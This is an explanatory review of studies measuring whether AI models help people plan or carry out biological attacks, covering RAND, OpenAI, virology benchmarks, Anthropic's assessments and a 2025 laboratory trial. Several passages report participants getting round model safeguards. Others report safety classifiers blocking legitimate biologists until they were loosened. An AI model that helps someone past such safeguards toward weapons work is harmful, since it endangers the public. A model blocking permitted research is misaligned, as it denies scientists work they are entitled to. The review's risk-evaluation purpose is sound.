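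The chat logs and interviews help explain the result. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. One team said it "just saves time". The other model gave more information, but its users had to check its answers, and the team most pleased with it on the first scenario received that scenario's lowest score. The models produced some troubling material, but the researchers judged that it generally matched what was already online. They did not test any model without safeguards, so their study could not address the concern Gopal and colleagues had raised about open models.

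The three extra teams all had access to a model and worked on the third scenario. Two had experience in operations but little in biology or language models, and they produced the worst and third-worst plans in the study. The third team was skilled at getting around a model's safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. It produced the best plan, with a score of 5.24. When RAND examined its logs, the team's success appeared to come from careful reading of published research, not from the model. Its score may also be somewhat high, since only four experts graded the plan and it did not go through the group discussion, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Still, scores varied much more from team to team than between teams with and without a model. With only 12 teams in the main comparison, variation that large could easily hide a real effect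 of having a model.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, described a larger trial of GPT-4. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each cohort were randomly assigned to use only the internet, and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Participants in the internet-only groups could be disqualified for using any AI tool, including the AI features in search engines.

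Participants worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: choosing an agent, acquiring it, growing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody learned the complete process for any of them. OpenAI measured five outcomes:

- accuracy, or whether the answer included the key steps;
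- completeness, or whether it included the details needed to carry them out;
- innovation;
- the time taken;
- how difficult the participant found the task.

A specialist from Gryphon Scientific graded the first three on ten-point scales without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert and an automated grader then checked the scores.

| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
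|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant under the analysis OpenAI chose, and the other three outcomes showed no clear effect. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

The gain in completeness may partly reflect how people recorded their answers. GPT-4 writes long, detailed answers, while someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down. The larger gains among experts are also hard to interpret, because the two cohorts used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The study therefore can't show whether experts gained more because they knew more biology or because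 of the version they used.

OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous material could already be found with a quick search. Since bioterrorism is rare, they thought that access to laboratories and expertise was more likely to be the bottleneck. Mouton and colleagues had made a similar point using a database that listed only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. This fits the blocker principle, but the rarity of attacks doesn't show which obstacle prevents them, since attacks would also be rare if few people wanted to use such weapons.

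### Marcus and the Bonferroni correction

OpenAI's choice of statistics drew the sharpest criticism. The company had disclosed in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without adjusting for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, cited this footnote in criticizing the company in his newsletter.

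A test at the usual 0.05 threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find, so researchers who run many tests will probably get some false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in m tests is 1 − 0.95^m. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less by lowering the threshold for each test to 0.05 ÷ m.

| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm without correction | Threshold for each test after correction |
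|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.001 |

OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks in two cohorts, giving 50 possible comparisons. If the correction for multiple comparisons covers all 50, a difference counts as significant only when chance alone would produce one at least that large in fewer than one in 1,000 studies. If it covers only the ten comparisons of accuracy, the threshold is one in 200. A real but moderate effect can easily miss either threshold with only 25 people in each group.

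Marcus argued that the correction belongs in "fishing expeditions", where researchers try many hypotheses and report whichever one works. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, so he thought it should have run a single test of that. He believed the company had, probably by accident, made a real result look like nothing, which is the reverse of how statistics are usually abused. He also noted that a non-significant result can't prove there is no effect.

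Marcus was right on the main point. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger could do much more harm than raising a false alarm, and the correction makes misses more likely. But OpenAI measured several outcomes, and the uncorrected result for total accuracy would be more convincing if OpenAI had named that as the main outcome in advance. Marcus also called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

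Another of his arguments is weaker than it looks because it treats related results as independent. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compared this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to do better on every task.

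### One expert in 25, and four in 25

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it considered more worrying. On the task of preparing an agent for use, 1 of the 25 experts with only the internet reached that score, compared with 4 of the 25 with GPT-4, a difference of 12 percentage points. Marcus pointed out that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to reach it.

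If GPT-4 made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it about one time in six, according to a one-sided Fisher exact test. The test assumes that the same five experts would have succeeded in either group. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five people out of 50, and in 369,380 of them, or about 17%, at least four come from a given group of 25. OpenAI used a slightly different test and also found no significant difference.

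So the result is weak evidence that GPT-4 helped. It is also very weak evidence that GPT-4 didn't help, because the study had little chance of detecting an effect of this size. If the true success rates were 4% without the model and 16% with it, a study with 25 experts in each group would have only about a 22% chance of reaching the ordinary 0.05 threshold on the Fisher test. Raising that chance to 80% would require roughly 90 experts in each group, and more with a Bonferroni correction.

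Marcus had also chosen this task after seeing the results, and the correction is meant to guard against singling out one striking figure among five tasks. That is a good reason to test the finding again on new people, but not to treat it as zero.

RAND's study had the same difficulty. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about one point on the nine-point scale, but their published figures suggest that one point was the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. If so, the study would have missed a true effect of one point about half the time. The true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the plans' average score was around 3.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. RAND's result therefore makes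 a very large benefit from the models of summer 2023 unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a modest one.

### How the results became reassurance

The summaries for the public were more confident than the full report. RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) said that the results suggested today's models "do not increase the operational risk of a biological attack" by a non-state actor. In the full report, Mouton and colleagues had written that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

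Matthew Walsh made the same kind of objection in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Walsh 2024). He thought RAND's conclusion, as worded in its report and press release, might overstate the results because the experiment had examined only the ability to write a plan. He thought OpenAI's phrase about uplift in "biological threat creation" might also go too far, since its participants had looked up information but created nothing. The words "at most" are also a problem because they imply an upper limit on the effect, which a non-significant average from a small study doesn't provide.

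The MIT papers had drawn conclusions about what attackers would be able to do from what a model can output. RAND's summary inferred that there was no added risk of an attack from the lack of a detectable difference between written plans. Both inferences skip the same intermediate steps, although they reach opposite conclusions.

Walsh also raised problems that a larger sample would not fix. RAND did not name the models it used, which made it hard to repeat the work or relate the result to a particular kind of model. In OpenAI's scoring, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who knew nearly everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. A company that tests its own product also has an apparent conflict of interest, but an outside group may not be able to get the unreleased or unguarded versions that matter most.

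### The control group becomes normal

By the end of 2024, there was still little published evidence on whether language models help people gather information for a biological attack. Peppin and colleagues found four main studies: the classroom exercise, RAND's, OpenAI's, and Anthropic's test of its model Claude 3. Only the classroom exercise lacked an internet comparison. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" but did not fully describe its methods or say whether the result was significant. Gryphon Scientific was involved in all three studies with a comparison, so their results were not fully independent.

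Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with the internet. For the reasons above, the studies support only the weaker claim that nobody had shown a meaningful increase, and the tests could have missed one. Their emphasis on the later stages of the process is better supported, since no study had yet connected better access to information with success at those stages. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials, which is reassuring if the concern is novices. Gopal and colleagues had used a similar figure to raise alarm about trained insiders, arguing that as many as 30,000 researchers might already be able to assemble an influenza virus.

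Testing practice changed more clearly than opinion did. Researchers who claim to measure uplift now normally compare AI models with the internet or a search engine. Anthropic did this in its later planning trials, as did Amazon and Nemesys Insights in their trial of attack plans. Control groups made the research more informative in a way the pseudonymous critic had asked for, because they allow a study to produce a result against the hypothesis, as RAND's did.

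Studies without an internet comparison continue to appear, including from RAND. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from their colleagues Mouton et al. (2024). Brent and McKelvey held extended dialogues with three models from 2024, which were newer than the ones Mouton et al. had tested, and judged that the models could already guide a motivated user in developing biological weapons. The study provides expert evidence about what those models could output, but it did not measure how a person would have done without them.

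The forecast by Gopal and colleagues has held up better than their experiment. The controlled studies of early 2024 could not test the forecast because it concerned future models. The gains that Anthropic later measured with its safeguards removed support it, but only for written planning. In 2025, researchers ran a randomised trial to test whether such gains carry over to laboratory work.

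## Virology tests and the argument over hands-on laboratory skill

The studies of 2023 and early 2024 mostly examined whether chatbots help people find and organise information. But experiments also fail for reasons that aren't described in any published method, and a beginner may not know what to change without advice from an experienced colleague. In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that measures whether models can give such advice.

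### Questions from the laboratory

Each of the test's 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

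For a human comparison, SecureBio asked virologists which methods they knew best and gave them questions on those methods. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used the same test, reports that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each of them. The Economist's *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) puts the number of virologists at about three dozen, so about two of them did better than o3.

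| Who took the test | Score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on their own specialties | 22.1% | 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 2025 |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | September 2026 |

A score of 22% makes the virologists look worse than they were, because each question in the comparison lists four to ten statements and only someone who picks out every correct one gets credit. Suppose a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. At 85% per statement, it is about 44%, so on these simplified assumptions o3 doubled the experts' score by judging 85 of every 100 statements correctly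 instead of 74.

The experts also worked alone, which virologists seldom do. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls doctoral students taking failed experiments to several colleagues, each with years of practice in a variation of the technique. A single specialist with half an hour is therefore a weaker baseline than a working laboratory. The newest models may match teams as well, since The Economist describes scores of 55% to 61% as on a par with those of teams of top virologists.

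An answer counts as correct if it matches the consensus of the few virologists behind the question. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have learned from what many specialists have written about their experience, while each human has only their own. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, so some of the remaining "errors" may be correct answers.

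Small differences between the best models' scores now mean little. In 2026, Anthropic updated the software it uses to run the test, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. The test has also changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a full set of 279 questions, with experts scoring 21.1% on the part without images. Scores on that version aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

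AI Frontiers and SecureBio differed on how much danger the scores indicate. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that public AI systems "now risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". SecureBio was more careful, pointing out that the test doesn't measure hazard, because every technique in it is a standard one that researchers use daily for beneficial work. It partly accepted the objection that a person needs considerable knowledge to ask such detailed questions, but replied that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner far enough to get stuck and need to ask them. That is plausible, but the test did not involve beginners, so it shows that models give correct advice without showing that an amateur could act on it. SecureBio also asked some of the participating virologists whether a model this good would speed up their research.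 Almost all expected large gains, but none was using one yet.

### Safeguards for a risk that companies could not rule out

At the end of 2024, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available added no meaningful risk beyond that of the internet. Within weeks, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that rapid progress on benchmarks was making large-scale risks from near-future models harder to rule out.

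Anthropic's planning trials provided evidence from people as well as from models. Biodefence experts graded the participants' plans against a detailed rubric, and the group with Claude scored higher and made far fewer critical errors. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. If the internet-only group scored 25%, the baseline that Ho and Berg cited, the group with Claude averaged about 63%.

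Anthropic contrasted this with RAND's earlier finding of no significant difference and attributed the change to better models. Better models are probably part of the explanation, but RAND's teams used models with their safeguards on, whereas Anthropic had removed them, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the models' improvement.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers, programs that monitor users' questions and the model's answers and block a narrow class of harmful information. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI had changed its position a month earlier, concluding that its models were approaching "high risk", the level at which they could substantially increase the likelihood and frequency of bioterrorist attacks. The Economist reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and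 Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The evidence from 2025 supports only the claim that companies can't rule out that their models make an attack more likely, which is much weaker than the claim that the models do. Once models outscored specialists, companies could no longer cite low benchmark scores as reassurance, even though the high scores didn't show that a novice could build anything. Losing that reassurance may be reason enough for a company to add a safeguard, provided the safeguard isn't too burdensome.

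The filters turned out to have a considerable drawback, because they also stopped legitimate biologists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August Anthropic cut biology blocks on its main public model by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the arrangement since November, in which the same underlying model is offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while life scientists who want Mythos must apply through a verification programme.

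### Novices at a computer

A February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested beginners, whom the virology test had not included. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with several leading models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and programming skills typically each did one long computing task under one of the two conditions. Participants working with only the internet had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

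On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet and 22.2% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3%, 10.4% and 31.0%. In molecular biology, experts still scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3% for novices with models. The comparison with experts isn't quite even, because experts had at most half an hour per question, while novices had what the study called ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

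The headline figure was that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". This is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The study's adjusted accuracy figures are about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with models. That is still a large gain, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

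Models gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virus-design problem. The internet-only group scored 58% and the group with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this meant participants had to read the right literature but not find it. If so, much of the models' benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding the right material. But some participants' instructions for this task lacked a required section, and some models refused to help, so the result is a weak basis for any conclusion.

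The study also found that 89.6% of participants with models did not mention any difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues concluded that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. This goes too far, because participants who mentioned no difficulty may never have been refused. The virology test also deliberately leaves out the most hazardous material, so a model that answers its questions has not necessarily failed to block help with a weapon.

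Models working alone often did better than novices using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, almost twice the average for novices with models. The novices didn't always know which answers to trust, even though 83% of them tried to check the models' answers. When participants with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the internet-only group.

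### Can anyone put the skill into words?

All these results concern advice and written answers. Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs tacit knowledge, and specialists disagree about how much this protects the public. The reassuring view has three premises:

1. Making a biological weapon takes skills that written instructions don't convey.
2. A small, secret group would have great difficulty building up those skills by itself.
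3. A language model can't supply them.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has collected oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, defends all three. Brent and McKelvey argue that companies have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that their safety tests therefore understate the risk.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from Soviet history that instructions are not enough. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory's staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. It took five years to achieve production, including three years of experiments to adapt the method to the factory's equipment, staff and surroundings. Something similar happened with smallpox. These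 were professionals with state funding and the designers' own notes, so a novice with good instructions should expect at least as much trouble.

Brent and McKelvey answer with the case of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who made the explosives for his 2011 bomb without formal scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, reviews their account. In their account, Breivik learned mostly from the internet, obtained his materials, carried out several difficult chemical procedures and solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

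Breivik's case is a better objection to the premise about small groups than to the one about instructions. He needed more than instructions, and his notes describe repeated troubleshooting and choices that depended on circumstances. But he acquired the skill by practising alone and in secret. The best reply to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is that tacit knowledge can be necessary and a determined person may still be able to learn enough of it.

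However, one success is little evidence of how often such people fail, because those who give up seldom leave a record. Explosives are also a doubtful guide to biology, because a living agent can die or become contaminated. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that both superpowers' programmes at times had contamination problems they could not overcome. She also argues that secrecy makes learning harder, since most covert programmes start with little expertise and organise themselves to avoid detection. If the internet was enough for Breivik in 2011, without an AI model, his example suggests that determined amateurs are more dangerous in general, but that AI adds less to the danger.

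The premise about models depends partly on what "tacit" means. For Brent and McKelvey, knowledge that someone can express in words is no longer tacit. They broke technical success into elements that a model can describe, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and used this framework to judge the guidance that models gave in their dialogues. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this definition captures only the part of tacit knowledge that people can turn into tips. Some skill is unconscious, so people who have it can't explain it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some is built into the way an organisation works.

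Her objection exposes a gap in their argument. If knowledge stops counting as tacit once a model can state it, then a long list of things models can state doesn't show how much tacit knowledge remains, or whether lacking it would stop an attacker. Brent and McKelvey showed that people can put more of this knowledge into words than many safety assessments assumed, but they did not measure how much is left.

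But her history doesn't settle the premise either. The Soviet factory in Kazakhstan first had documents and then had visiting scientists, and a model falls somewhere between the two. It can't stand at the bench and guide someone's hands, but unlike a document, it can suggest why an experiment failed from a photograph of the result. Anthropic makes a similar point about websites, which can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through a complex process. The Virology Capabilities Test was designed to measure this kind of troubleshooting help, and models now give it better than most specialists working alone. A model could probably have supplied some of what the visiting scientists brought, though nobody knows how much.

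Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's most persuasive argument is that someone who needs a model's help can't tell when the help is wrong, and that even instructions without errors don't teach manual skill. The novices who were certain and wrong more than half the time fit this worry well. In a laboratory, a wrong answer eventually produces a failed experiment, but a beginner may not be able to work out which of many steps caused the failure. Only laboratory work can show how often beginners recover from such mistakes. In a 2025 laboratory trial, novices with models did not do significantly better than novices with only the internet.

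The two sides also want different policies. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would put effort into export controls and treaty inspections, which disrupt a group's attempts to gain expertise and to fit the stages of a programme together. She warns against regulating new technology as a first response. Brent and McKelvey want better benchmarks and wider measures against misuse, though in the first version of their paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they conceded that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to help much.

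Another criticism in that version was that existing benchmarks don't measure how much models help people who are already skilled. This criticism can hold even if tacit knowledge is important, because a trained biologist already has much of the hands-on skill and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring specialty, which models are good at supplying.

### Faster work, with critical errors

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. In its assessment of the model, more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, tried to use it to develop plans for extremely destructive weapons. They rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an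 expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. According to Anthropic's report, the model could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session.

The specialists also found that the model tended to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on a user's bad ideas instead of challenging them. Several concluded that it was most helpful on subjects the user knew little about. One cautioned that it might only seem that way because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

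In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six who had only the internet, but their protocols averaged 4.3 critical errors, and the best had two. Protocols the model wrote without a human averaged 4.0.

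The comparison between models is less reliable. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for those using the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's users could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. The groups were small and the newer model appeared to do worse, so differences of one or two errors are hard to attribute to the models.

Because every protocol contained critical errors, anyone who followed one exactly would fail. A skilled and persistent group could still succeed by finding a mistake, correcting it and trying again. But Anthropic notes that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap between the document and successful laboratory work. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model could not replace an expert in the spring of 2026, but weaker evidence about how much it would help one. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity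 specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told The Economist that she was particularly concerned about people with some expertise.

Anthropic's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 had similar results. The biology experts' median rating was again 2, and those who had also tested its predecessor rated the new model no higher. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them into their plans, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict.

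A defensive exercise in the same assessment gave less support to the idea that scarce expertise is a barrier. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, devised ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the others', and one microbiologist's team beat a specialist's team on every measure. The exercise was entirely on paper. Every team had a model's help, so the results can't show how the teams would have compared without one, but seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without it.

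Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 might be able to give people with basic training significant help with known weapons, but could not replace the rare expertise needed for new ones. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion about new weapons but objected that the finding relied heavily on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its biological and chemical results.

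## The 2025 laboratory trial and the experts who forecast its result

Earlier trials had shown that people with AI models can write better plans and answer more questions correctly, but had not shown whether those people also do better at laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest test of this so far. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Most of the specialists who forecast the result had expected the models to help much more.

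### Eight weeks with almost no instructions

Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It ran for 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work. Staff taught everyone laboratory safety and gave them four hours of general training in using AI models. After that, participants received goals but no methods, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

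The three core tasks were:

- **cell culture:** keeping human cells alive and multiplying through three rounds of transfer to new dishes;
- **molecular cloning:** joining pieces of DNA into two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA;
- **virus production:** getting human cells to make a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

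Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, had access to all the main models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology answers. The models included o3, which had just outscored most specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had just tightened its safeguards. The other 76 people had only the internet, and Active Site blocked AI tools on their devices, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four people in the internet-only group later admitted occasionally using AI to study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

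The team registered its main outcome publicly before the trial began, and its analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them to the assessors, so the assessors couldn't tell which came from participants with access to AI models. After the trial, but while the group assignments were still secret, the team cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original level because it had supplied too little DNA for anyone to reach that level. Gary Marcus had wanted OpenAI to follow up its 2024 study with a single preregistered test, and this trial had one, though with novices instead of experts.

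### Four people against five

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the bottom row, five people succeeded without models and four succeeded with them. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three quarters of the time (P = 0.759). Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead.

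Neither percentage is an estimate of how many novices could make a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified the cloning, and kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, adds that the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. A real attacker would face more obstacles, but could also spend much longer than 156 hours on them.

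The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with models (P = 0.059). The team had chosen in advance to use a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the models' favour. The more common two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and the analysis leaves out everyone who dropped out. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

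Oddly, the models seemed to help most with cell culture and gave no advantage in cloning. Someone who believed that models can convey facts but not hands-on skill would have predicted the reverse, because cell culture requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, while much of cloning consists of choosing DNA sequences on a screen. The team had expected cell culture to be difficult because those skills are standard examples of tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it.

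Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with models than without completed every step except the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a few able people can raise the figures for a whole series. Using a statistical analysis of how far people got, which allows for this within each task, the team estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that models helped people get started and make progress, even if few of them finished.

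### Why the trial could have missed a doubling

Active Site had planned for much higher success rates. Its pilot work suggested that 18.8% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But participants had to pass all three tasks to count as successes, and cloning and virus production proved far harder than the pilots had indicated.

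A trial has little statistical power when almost everyone fails, because there are few successes to compare. With 6.6% succeeding in the internet-only group, Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which is a rise to about 12%. For an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%, the chance was 73%. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need a little over 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise.

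The trial found no significant difference, but the models may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with models to 6.9 points better, so a gain or a loss of five points would fit the data. The interval does exclude the gain of more than 21 points that the pilot work had suggested. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make a large difference to novices under these conditions, but weak evidence about whether they made a small one.

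After the trial, the team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The team assumed that AI's effects on different tasks were related but not identical, so the many successes in cell culture could help estimate the effect on tasks with few successes. The model also accounted for differences in participants' skill. The best estimate was that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive. For the core tasks together, the estimated factor was 1.3, although the AI group did slightly worse in the raw figures.

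The 1.4 estimate is more meaningful if the tasks are similar. If models are good at explaining cell culture and bad at choosing DNA, an average over both describes neither well. The team also turned to this analysis only because the main outcome had so few successes. The estimate is a reasonable guess for someone who needs a number for planning, but the trial did not establish that models increase success by 40%.

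### What the forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the median forecasts for the core tasks with the actual results.

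| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' largest error was overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual rate. They expected AI to raise the success rate by 10 points, and the superforecasters expected it to rise by 8. Relative to the starting rate, however, the virologists expected less from the models. They predicted a third more successes with AI, while the superforecasters predicted twice as many. These are comparisons of medians, so they are only a rough guide to what individuals thought.

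Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner with nobody to ask. Active Site's trial designers made a similar mistake even after consulting experts and running pilots. The virologists expected tacit knowledge to be less of an obstacle here than it was, which is some evidence against the view that specialists know best how much it protects the public.

The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The difference between virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for people with models came closest (p = 0.065). Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups together gave p-values of 0.239 for people with models and 0.727 for people with the internet alone. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, so the ordering is plausible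 but uncertain. It also comes from a single trial with an unexpectedly low result, which would have made any group inclined to guess low look accurate, whatever its reasons.

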